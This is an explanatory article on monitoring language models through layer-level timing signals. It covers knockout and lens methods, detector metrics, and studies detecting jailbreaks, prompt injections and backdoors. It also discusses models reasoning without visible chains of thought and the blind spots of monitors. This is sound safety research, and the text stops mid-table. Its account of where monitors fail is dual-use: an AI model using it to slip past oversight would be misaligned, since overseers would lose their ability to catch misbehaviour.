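# Timing of internal computation as a signal for runtime monitoring of language models

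## What timing means inside a language model

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then selects a token, appends it and repeats. Each prediction passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer adjusts the result of the one below. The timing of internal computation is the layer at which a given step happens. Examples include the layer at which a fact from early in the prompt reaches the place where the model forms its prediction, and the layer at which the prediction stops changing.

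AI safety researchers care about these depths because an unusual one might serve as a warning. A jailbreak (a prompt built to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse), a deceptive answer, or an input unlike anything in the training data may involve unusual computation. A program that monitors the layers could then detect it before the reply is sent. This signal doesn't depend on clock time, because a standard model runs every token through every layer in the same order, however easy or hard the token is.

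### From the prompt to the next token

The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 entries. Every position in the text keeps its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

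hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the vector that enters layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer adds. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. The vector at the top of the stack therefore equals the vector at any lower layer plus everything that the layers in between added. The model rescales this top vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one score per vocabulary token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

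Each layer has two parts, a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network), which processes each position separately, and attention, which gives each position a weighted mixture of information from only itself and earlier positions. Information can't move between positions any other way, so without attention the vector at the last word of a long prompt would reflect only that word.

The next token depends only on the top vector at the final token, the last position in the text so far. Earlier positions can influence the prediction only through the information that attention carries from them to later positions. So any information in the prompt that bears on the answer must reach the final token at some layer, early enough for the remaining layers to use it.

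### Arrival, settling and position

Take a short invented prompt:

> The key is under the blue pot. Lie to the visitor: the key is under the

If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt has 18 tokens and the final token is "the". Suppose that a model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, continues with "red". (The layer numbers in this example are as invented as the pot.)

Up to layer 13, the vector at the final "the" contains little that is specific to this prompt. At layers 14 and 15, attention brings in the relevant information from "blue" and "Lie". This short run of layers is called the arrival layer. Researchers can locate it by blocking attention between chosen positions at chosen layers and checking whether the output changes, a method called attention knockout.

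We can decode the final token's vector after each layer into a provisional next word, skipping the remaining layers. For example, the top guess might be "mat" through layer 16, "blue" from layer 17 to layer 22, and "red" from layer 23 onwards. This sequence of guesses is the prediction trajectory. The settling layer is the earliest layer after which the guess no longer changes, which is layer 23 in this example. Belrose and colleagues call this the prediction depth.

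Timing can also mean a position in the text. The first sign of a problem in the prompt is the ninth token, "Lie". A monitor that also reads the reply has another chance to detect the problem at position 19, where the model outputs "red". *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the model's internal state token by token through the reply to catch jailbreaks that a check on the prompt has missed.

These quantities don't have to change together. If the prompt said "Tell" instead of "Lie to", the arrival layer might stay the same while the settling layer drops to 17, because the model now keeps its first sensible guess, "blue". Moving the instruction about the visitor to the front of the prompt would change the position of the warning, perhaps without changing either depth.

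Real models show a similar gap between when information arrives and when the answer settles. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B sums such as 42 + 20 − 15 to answer in a single token. The final token needed to receive the numbers only at layers 15 and 16, but the right answer was not reliably among the top three decoded guesses until about layer 24. A monitor that recorded only arrivals would miss what happened in the eight layers between.

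### What a monitor can read

A runtime monitor watches a model while it is in use and can block an output, return a safe fallback or call in a human. How well this can work depends on the model's monitorability as well as on the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.

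Most current monitors read text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now commonly use a second language model to review an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers), or both. These monitors can miss reasoning that a model doesn't write down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before it.

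In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought as their pretraining improves, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over the content of its written reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

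Any reasoning that a standard model doesn't write out must happen in its layers. This has led to interest in activation monitoring, which examines the model's internal vectors (the activations) instead of its text. The findings above show that text is becoming a worse place to look for a model's reasoning, but not that activations will be easier to read than text.

The usual tool for activation monitoring is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest kind takes the vector h at one layer and computes a score w·h + b, with the weights w and the constant b learned from labelled examples ("jailbreak", "harmless"). A probe takes little compute to run, but Belrose and colleagues note that probes may rely on features that have nothing to do with how the model itself performs. A probe of this kind detects particular content at one layer, whereas a timing monitor would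 compare layers. A timing monitor might also need no examples of attacks, since it could learn normal timing from harmless traffic and flag deviations.

### How to judge a detector

Any such detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

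Suppose a detector gives three attacks the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless prompts the scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.6, it catches two of the three attacks, a true-positive rate of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the four harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 25%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, it catches all three attacks and still wrongly flags only one harmless prompt.

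AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The attack scores higher in ten of the example's twelve such pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

A monitor with a good AUROC can still be useless, because attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 15% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it raises 95 correct alarms and almost 150,000 false ones. A 15% false-positive rate is realistic. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that reads every layer at the final token before the reply begins. Its threshold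 was set to flag 10% of harmless inputs. In tests on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training and later set off by a trigger, it flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% of harmless inputs on average, depending on the model.

### The hypothesis and the case for it

The hypothesis under test is that inputs that make a model compute abnormally will also show abnormal timing. Belrose and colleagues proposed a similar hypothesis in 2023, that the prediction trajectory on anomalous inputs should differ from the trajectory on normal ones and that a detector could use the difference. The timing hypothesis could fail in two ways. A bad input might not change the computation, or the change might not show up as a shift in depth.

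There is decent evidence for the first. When a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, a model tends to imitate the errors. Belrose and colleagues, extending earlier work by Halawi and others, decoded predictions layer by layer on such prompts. In three models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. Later layers overrode the better answer, which is the kind of change a timing monitor would need to detect.

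They then tested detection directly by giving Pythia 12B, an open research model, nine multiple-choice tasks with and without an added line telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. An outlier detector trained only on normal trajectories reached an AUROC of 1.00 on five of the tasks. It did much worse on some others, including the science questions of SciQ, where its AUROC was 0.64. The attack had also worked less well on SciQ, lowering accuracy only from 95.5% to 62.6%. Detection was generally strongest where the attack succeeded, which fits the idea that the detector picks up a real change in the computation.

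Min and colleagues argue that the vector changes smoothly from one layer to the next on ordinary inputs, but jumps abnormally under attack because the attack has to redirect it. Their monitor flagged 92–100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks across four models.

Work on jailbreaks also gives reason to monitor layers before the final one. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) finds that the jailbreak signal is concentrated in the intermediate layers and weaker at the final layer. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), jailbreak prompts tend to resemble malicious prompts in the shallow layers and become more like harmless ones in the deeper layers. A monitor that used only the final layer might miss them.

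### Reasons to doubt it

None of this evidence isolates timing. The detector of Belrose and colleagues receives the log probability of every answer at every layer, and the monitor of Min and colleagues receives the size of the change at every layer. An unusually large change at an ordinary depth would trigger either one. These results support the claim that abnormal inputs make a model compute differently, but not the stronger claim that they make it compute early or late.

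A simpler method also did about as well. Belrose and colleagues compared their detector with a baseline that measures how far the middle layer's vector lies from those of normal examples. The trajectory method beat the baseline on only one of the nine tasks and lost clearly on two. If the middle layer alone is enough, following the whole trajectory may not be worth the extra effort.

A more basic problem is that late settling may reflect the difficulty of the question. In the same paper, questions with a late settling layer also tended to be the ones Pythia took longest to learn in training. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks in the published results, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) treats the share of tokens that settle in the deepest layers as a measure of the model's effort. If that is right, a monitor that flags late settling would mostly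 flag people who ask hard questions.

Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, examined six open models and found that tokens settle late in most of them, at a layer that varies by token and by model. Judging whether a token settled unusually late therefore requires measuring what is usual for that model on that kind of text.

Harmless rewording can also change the computation a model uses. The two-layer transfer that Mamidanna and colleagues found for bare sums also sufficed when they put the sum into words ("The sum of 3 and 4 is"). It failed almost completely when they posed the same addition as a story about cookies or a line of Python. The full model still got over 99% of those right, so it must have used some computation that the stripped-down route left out. A monitor whose baseline came from bare sums might therefore flag the story problem as abnormal.

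Different attacks also show up at different depths. Min and colleagues report preliminary evidence that jailbreaks cause their largest anomalies in early layers, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model processes) in middle layers, and backdoors in later layers, at a depth that depends on the model. For this reason, they add up the evidence from all layers. This works for their monitor, but it means giving up simple rules such as treating late anomalies as the sign of an attack.

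Some attacks may not disturb the computation much. A jailbreak that wraps a harmful request in a story could succeed because the model handles it like any other story, and the model may process the lie about the blue pot through its layers in the same way as a line of dialogue in a novel. The hypothesis is true only if the timing of bad inputs differs from that of harmless inputs that are just as hard and just as strangely worded, so comparing bad inputs with easy, ordinary prompts is not enough to test it.

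## Measuring when information reaches the final token

Most researchers use attention knockout to find the arrival layer, because looking at the vectors isn't enough. A fact can stay at an earlier position for many layers before reaching the final token, and it can reach the final token without affecting the answer.

### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is "Apple"). They called "Beats Music" the subject and the other words the relation. For each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), they collected about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly.

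Attention in each layer runs in several parallel units called heads. In each head, the model computes a raw score for every position that the final token can attend to, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight(r, c) = softmax[ s(r, c) + M(r, c) ]

Here s(r, c) is the score that position r gives to position c, and M(r, c) is normally 0 for every earlier position. If M(r, c) is −∞ instead, the weight becomes exactly 0 and nothing can pass from c to r in that layer. A knockout experiment uses this as follows:

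1. Run the model normally and record the probability of its answer.
2. Choose a link to cut, such as the final token's attention to the subject.
3. Set M to −∞ for that link in every head of a few consecutive layers, and run the model again.
4. Record how far the answer's probability falls.
5. Move the window of layers up by one and repeat.

The answer's probability should fall furthest when the window covers the layers at which the information normally moves. Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Cutting the final token's link to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle-to-upper layers. Cutting its link to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject. The subject information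 moved at the same depth whether the subject came first in the sentence or later.

In this task, information about the subject seems to reach the final token late because the model is still processing it. In the early layers, the multilayer perceptrons add associations to the vector at the subject's last token, so that "Iron Man" comes to include "Marvel" and "Stark". Attention then selects one of these associations and moves it to the final token. In 68% of the GPT-2 sentences, the model's eventual answer was the top word decoded from what attention added to the final token in at least one layer. That word had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector.

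### What a knockout can miss

The measured layer depends on experimental choices that have little to do with the prompt, such as how many layers are blocked at once. When Geva and colleagues blocked GPT-2's final token from attending to the relation in only one layer at a time, the effect was not significant, perhaps because several layers share that transfer. Blocking more layers at once did more damage but located the transfer less precisely. Models also attend heavily to the first token, so blocking attention to it does harm regardless of what the token means. When the first position was left open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%.

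The cut also changes links it was meant to leave alone. Suppose one head gives a weight of 0.6 to "blue", 0.3 to "pot" and 0.1 to "key". Setting the score for "blue" to −∞ raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, because the weights must still add up to 1. The final token loses the input from "blue" and gets more than usual from "pot" and "key". He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, avoid this by setting the weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the others at 0.3 and 0.1. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models choose between options in a prompt, controls for the side effects by cutting other kinds of link in the same layers.

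A more serious problem is that information can reach the final token indirectly. For example, a comma after the question can attend to the question, and the final token can then get the question's content from the comma. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports this in models that take images as well as text. When the question was placed last, cutting the direct link between it and the answer position lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532, because the tokens in between still passed along the question's content.

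Hiding the tokens from every other position as well can close these relays. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) does this for a hidden trigger that makes a 32-layer model change language. Layers 0 and 17 were critical. Hiding the trigger only in the late layers had no effect because its information had already moved to other positions. A monitor that checked for attention to the trigger in late layers would therefore miss it.

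Another way is to ignore the route and ask when the final token holds what it needs. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, did so for safety judgements. They paired inputs that differ in one detail, such as "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" with the same picture of a cliff edge. They copied the final token's vector at layer h from the safe run into the unsafe run and computed

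recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

where each P is the probability that the model assigns to "safe". A recovery of 0 means that the copied vector changed nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the whole safe verdict. They define the handoff layer as the first layer at which the average recovery over all correctly judged pairs exceeds 0.5.

In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, the handoff to the final token came at layer 45. The information behind the verdict was at the changed word in the early layers and in the text after it in the middle layers. It then reached the final token mainly from that text, so knocking out only the direct link from the changed word to the final token would have been misleading. The handoff layers for pairs that differed in the picture and pairs that differed in a word were within one layer of each other. This is about the closest anyone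 has come to measuring an arrival layer for a safety judgement, but it is an average over matched pairs, and a live prompt has no matched harmless version to compare it with.

### How little transfer is enough

Knockout identifies links that a model needs, whereas Mamidanna and colleagues looked for the smallest set of links that still lets a model do arithmetic. They reduced Llama-3-8B's computation to three stages. In the first, the other tokens do not yet transfer information to the final token. They do so in the second, and in the third the final token completes the calculation without further input from them.

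The waiting stage needs a way to stop tokens from exchanging information without wrecking the vectors. Their solution, context-aware mean ablation, replaces the vector at position t after the first L layers with an average:

x̃ₜ⁽ᴸ⁾ = E[ m(x′, t, L) ], with x′ drawn from P(x | xₜ)

Here m(x′, t, L) is the vector that the first L layers produce at position t of prompt x′. The average is over prompts of the same kind that have the same token xₜ at that position. For the "20" in 42 + 20 − 15, these are many sums with 20 in the middle and random numbers elsewhere. The averaged vector still represents a 20 in the middle of a sum, but no longer represents the 42. At the final token, the average still represents that the answer to a sum comes next, but doesn't represent any of the numbers in the sum.

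The other two stages use attention-based peeking, which reverses a knockout by listing the positions each token may attend to and setting all other attention scores to −∞. During transfer, the final token may attend to every position, while every other token may attend only to itself. Afterwards, the final token may also attend only to itself. In both stages, all tokens can also attend to the first token, because blocking it ruins the model's performance.

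To judge the result, they use faithfulness, the accuracy of the reduced model s on prompts that the full model m gets right:

faithfulness(s) = P[ s(x) = y | m(x) = y ]

On sums of the form A + B + C, faithfulness stayed high when tokens waited through layer 14 but collapsed when they waited through layer 15. With waiting through layer 14 and transfer limited to layers 15 and 16, faithfulness was 0.995 on these sums, 0.944 on A + B − C and 0.995 on A − B − C. It was only 0.312 on A − B + C, but the full model is right on only 30% of those problems. The right answer became readable near layer 24 in both the reduced and full models, which suggests that they reach it in much the same way.

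A separate test on the full model supports the importance of these layers. Removing the final token's attention in layer 15 alone badly hurt performance on every kind of sum, and removing it in layer 16 alone hurt performance on all but two. But layer 13 also mattered for A − B − C, even though the reduced model does almost perfectly on that form with layer 13 still in the waiting period. So the shortest sufficient window can leave out a layer that the model uses in a normal run. Mamidanna and colleagues do not explain this difference.

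Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads between them, but the full model needs only a few of these to compute A + B + C. Removing the 59 least important heads left it with 98.8% accuracy, and removing the next three one at a time lowered accuracy to 90.6%, 54.8% and 6.6%. The reduced model had 95.5% accuracy with 59 heads removed. Three of the important heads each attended mainly to one of the three numbers. A monitor for this task could watch a handful of heads, using very little compute, if it had already identified the prompt as a sum.

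The two-layer window doesn't carry over to every model. The same layers worked well in Llama-3.1-8B, where faithfulness on three-number sums was at least 0.967, but Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B needed an earlier and longer transfer. In the best settings on two-number sums, tokens waited through layer 8 and the transfer ran over layers 9–15 in Pythia and 9–16 in GPT-J. Even then, faithfulness on addition was only 0.62 in Pythia and 0.65 in GPT-J, and performance didn't collapse sharply at any one layer.

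The window also depends on how the question is put:

| Addition prompt for Llama-3-8B | Full model's accuracy | Faithfulness with transfer at layers 15–16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A + B = | 0.962 | 0.854 |
| The sum of A and B is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| A story about John's and Jane's cookies | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| A short Python program | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The last two results don't show which transfers would be enough. In the cookie story, for example, the model may need to connect names, numbers and verbs before the final token can use any of them, and the waiting stage prevents those connections.

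The result also depends on the method used to make tokens wait. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler methods, including letting each token attend only to itself and the first token, and all four gave a faithfulness of zero. A researcher who had tried only those might have concluded that the model can't wait at all.

### Copying names and tracking objects

Copying a name from the prompt should be one of the simplest transfers of information. He et al. tested it on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base with 100 names, using prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name.

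The genie-in-a-bottle method gives the final token access to the name in only one window of layers. A first run computes the name's vector up to the start of the window. A second run lets the final token attend to that vector until the window ends. A third run puts the resulting final-token vector into a prompt without the name and finishes the computation. If the model still produces the name, that window was enough for the final token to get the information it needed.

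Windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers never worked in the first half of the model. Success peaked around layer 20, fell sharply around layer 24 for the two narrower widths and rose again near the top. Cutting the link instead of isolating it caused most failures in the same two groups of layers and few near layer 24. So even a simple copy can have two arrival periods. A monitor that reported a single layer, or the average of the two periods, might point to the region around layer 24, the only one in the upper half that hardly matters.

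Early layers still affected the outcome. He and colleagues stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the final token attend to it directly. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for Orwell. In two of the five prompt types, it often gave someone else's name or no name at all, and the final token's attention to the original name dropped in the late layers. Restoring the final token's original attention fixed almost all of those failures. Letting the other words attend to the name at only layers 5 and 6 also helped a lot. A disturbance in the early layers can therefore weaken the final token's attention much later without changing the layer at which the information arrives.

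Models can also retrieve an object directly from where it appears in the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B a list of seven objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one box contained. They found a set of 72 heads that matched the full model's accuracy. Some of these heads carry the position of the right box to the final token, and others use that position to attend directly to the object.

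This set of heads still worked fairly well after further training. Without any adjustment, it recovered 97% of the accuracy of a version fine-tuned on user conversations and 88–89% of the accuracy of two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. A monitor may therefore not need a new baseline after every model update. However, the circuits in the two arithmetic versions had grown to about 175 heads, so a baseline from the old model would miss part of the new computation.

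### Models without attention

Mamba models, a newer kind of language model, don't use attention. They carry a running state from each token to the next, so there is no explicit weight to cut between one token and a later one. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by rewriting the computation as a matrix of token-to-token influences and setting entries to zero. It compares several Mamba models with GPT-2 on 672 facts that all of them recalled correctly.

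Subject information reached the final token in the upper-middle layers in every model, as Geva and colleagues had found. But GPT-2 depended on the relation in the very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on it only in later ones. An order of arrival that is normal in one architecture would therefore look anomalous in another.

One of their results suggests that knockout can be misleading. In the original version of Mamba, cutting the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers pushed the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this. It seems more likely that the cut puts the model into a state it never enters in ordinary use than that the link normally suppresses the right answer so completely.

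Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found that the information arrived much more sharply in a small, 48-layer Mamba model. The prompt names three friends at an office and ends with two of them "gave a necklace to", and the model must name the third. They blocked the movement of answer-relevant information between tokens in all layers, then reopened one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first to help, and every set of reopened layers that reached this accuracy included layers 15 and 39. The useful output of layer 39 went only to the final token.

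That is about four fifths of the way up the model, compared with halfway for sums in Llama-3-8B. The task, architecture and method all differ, so it is unclear which of them causes the gap. In practice, someone would have to measure a normal range for each model and kind of prompt.

### When the right fact comes too late

For timing to work as a warning sign, bad timing should go with wrong answers. The best evidence for this comes from questions that require two facts in sequence. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first work out that the performer is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. They compared questions that a model got right with questions it got wrong even though it knew both facts separately.

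To find where a vector contains "John Lennon", they inserted it into a second prompt that asks the model to describe an entity, a method called Patchscopes. To find when information moved from "Imagine" to the final token, they accepted evidence from any of three methods: knockout in seven-layer windows, Patchscopes, or decoding what each layer added. For Llama-3-8B, the average layers were:

| Step | Right answers | Wrong answers |
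|---|---:|---:|
| "Imagine" yields "John Lennon" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information first moves to the final token | 10.15 | 7.45 |
| The final token yields "Yoko Ono" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In the wrong answers, the transfer happened early and the first fact was ready late. On average, information moved to the final token more than four layers before the model identified "John Lennon" as the performer of "Imagine". The final token may then have received an incomplete result, and by the time the right name was available, the remaining layers may no longer have held the fact about Lennon's spouse.

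Biran and colleagues tested that explanation by taking a vector from a later layer, putting it back at the same position in an earlier layer and letting the model continue. For 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This strongly supports the idea that depth was the problem in many cases. The method isn't a practical repair, because they had to try many pairs of layers and needed the right answer to recognise a success.

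The pattern doesn't hold in every model. For wrong answers, transfer was earlier in five of the six models, and the first fact was ready later in four. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because a knockout counted for right answers only if it made the answer wrong, but counted for wrong answers if it changed the text at all. The looser test may pick up less important transfers and make arrival look earlier than it is.

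A monitor that flags late arrival would have missed the failures in Llama-3-8B, where the transfer was early. The useful signal was the gap between two events, and measuring it required knowing which fact the model had to retrieve first. The sums studied by Mamidanna and colleagues don't have this two-step pattern, because the model can send all three numbers to the final token and do the arithmetic there.

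### What could run on live traffic

Researchers have also applied knockout to other behaviour, including lying, but a live monitor would have to repeat the procedure for every prompt. In a 32-layer model, moving the knockout window up one layer at a time for two groups of tokens takes around 60 extra runs.

If a run cuts only the final token's links, it takes about as much compute as generating one more token. Earlier positions never attend to the final token, so their vectors stay the same and the monitor can reuse them. The compute for sixty extra tokens might be acceptable before a long reply, but repeating the test at every token of the reply would multiply the compute for generation by roughly 60. Knockouts that also block relays through intermediate positions lose most of the saving from reuse, because they change the vectors at those positions.

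It is also unclear which links to cut. Geva and colleagues knew which words were the subject, but someone monitoring real users doesn't know in advance which words matter and could at best cut whole blocks, such as the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document.

Mean ablation is even less suitable. It requires a set of prompts that share a form but differ in their details. Such a set is easy to generate for sums, but there is no obvious one for a stranger's three-page email. The resulting window also describes the set as a whole, so it can't show that one prompt is unusual.

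The most practical alternative is to split up what attention has already computed. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, write the output of attention at one position as

Attn = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)

where αʰⱼ is the weight that head h gives to position j, and fʰ(xⱼ) is the vector that the head produces from that position. Each term is one token's contribution through one head. All the ingredients come from a single ordinary run.

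To turn a contribution into a number, they compare it with the total. Let y be the position's vector after attention, which is the sum of all the contributions and the vector that was already there. For each part z,

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of z is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. For example, if the parts are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then y is (4, 2), the proximities are 4 and 2, and the importances are two thirds and one third. A part that points the wrong way gets zero.

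A monitor could add up the importance of a block of text at each layer and treat the layer with the highest total as the block's arrival layer. Jailbreak researchers similarly divide importance by block of text to compute a dominance score for attack suffixes. On a batch of 50 name-completion prompts, Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds to find the important connections, while an automated search that repeatedly patches the model took 8 minutes.

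The method is fast because it doesn't test anything causally, so a large contribution may have no effect on the answer if later layers cancel it. In two tasks on a small version of GPT-2, the method recovered the heads that earlier causal studies had found, along with several that are active whatever the task. This check on heads doesn't establish that the contribution peaks at the layer where a knockout does the most damage on any given prompt. Someone building a monitor would want to compare those layers first, on a few thousand prompts.

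The raw numbers also need a baseline. In Llama 2, attention contributions tend to be more frequent in the lower layers, and the pattern depends heavily on the current token's part of speech. Part of speech is less of a problem before the reply begins, because the final token in a chat is usually the same template token for every prompt, but it becomes a problem again as soon as the model starts to write.

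Splitting a single layer's output doesn't solve the relay problem either, since a contribution from a comma's position may carry information that came from the question. *DePass* (2025) addresses this by keeping each input token's share separate throughout the model. This gives a fuller account of where information came from, but it requires carrying many partial vectors through the model instead of one.

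A compromise is to run the causal tests in advance. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses such tests to train a simple predictor that estimates, from each head's attention weights, how much removing a piece of text would change the output. Its estimates are about as good as those of methods that need far more computation. The estimates don't show when a source's information reached the final token, so a timing monitor would still have to break them down by layer.

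| Method | Cost for a new prompt | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout (Geva and colleagues) | One extra run per window and group of tokens | Yes, for the links it cuts |
| Final-token patching (Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues) | A matched second prompt and one run per layer | Yes, but the handoff layer is an average over pairs |
| Mean ablation with peeking (Mamidanna and colleagues) | Many runs on similar prompts to compute the averages, then one per setting | Yes, for a set of prompts |
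| Genie-in-a-bottle (He and colleagues) | Three partial runs per window and a control prompt | Yes, for whether a window is enough |
| Patchscopes (Biran and colleagues) | Several generations for each pair of layers | No, it finds what can be decoded |
| Splitting attention output (Ferrando and Voita) | One ordinary run and some arithmetic | No |
| Tracking each token's share (*DePass*) | One run with many partial vectors | No |
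| Learned attention weights (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*) | One ordinary run, after training on causal tests | No, it predicts a causal effect |

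## Measuring when the prediction settles

A monitor can find, without extra runs of the model, the layer where the prediction settles, because it can decode the vectors that an ordinary run already produces. The result depends heavily on how the monitor decodes them and on what counts as a change in the prediction.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the vector h from any layer and treats it as the top vector:

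LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] W

LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling step and W is its output matrix. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

The layers that the logit lens skips add a lot, and some of what they add is the same for every input. If the upper layers reduce the score of "the" for every prompt, the logit lens leaves out that reduction and scores "the" too high at every lower layer. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over many texts and comparing the averages with those of the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

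Layers can also represent the same feature along different directions, and the output matrix matches only the directions the last layer uses. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the last token the model had read. A settling layer measured this way would depend more on the lens than on the prompt.

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer l:

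TunedLensₗ(h) = LogitLens(Aₗh + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ translates the directions used at layer l into those used at the last layer, and the vector bₗ approximates what the remaining layers add on average. Training adjusts only Aₗ and bₗ, not the model itself. It minimises the difference between the decoded prediction and the model's final prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training them for every layer takes under an hour on one server with eight graphics processors. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth.

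A learned correction could rely on information in the vector that the model itself doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's output, erased each one from the model's own vectors and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

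A tuned lens can also keep working after the model is fine-tuned. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. A developer could therefore keep the same lens after an update, although the update may still change the layer at which predictions normally settle.

### Two definitions that can disagree

Hu uses a last-change rule, as in the earlier example of the blue pot:

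settling layer = min{ l : guess(l′) = guess(last) for every l′ ≥ l }

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* uses a threshold rule, which compares whole distributions instead of top guesses. Let pₗ be the distribution decoded at layer l and p the final one. The distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

Dₗ = H((p + pₗ)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(pₗ)

where H is entropy, −Σ p log p. With base-2 logarithms, Dₗ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The token settles at the first layer where Dₗ is at most a chosen threshold g.

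Take the prompt about the blue pot again, with an invented model that has eight layers and only three words to choose from:

| Layer | "mat" | "blue" | "red" | Top guess | Distance to final |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | mat | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | mat | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | mat | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | blue | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | blue | 0.06 |
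| 5 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.44 | blue | 0.02 |
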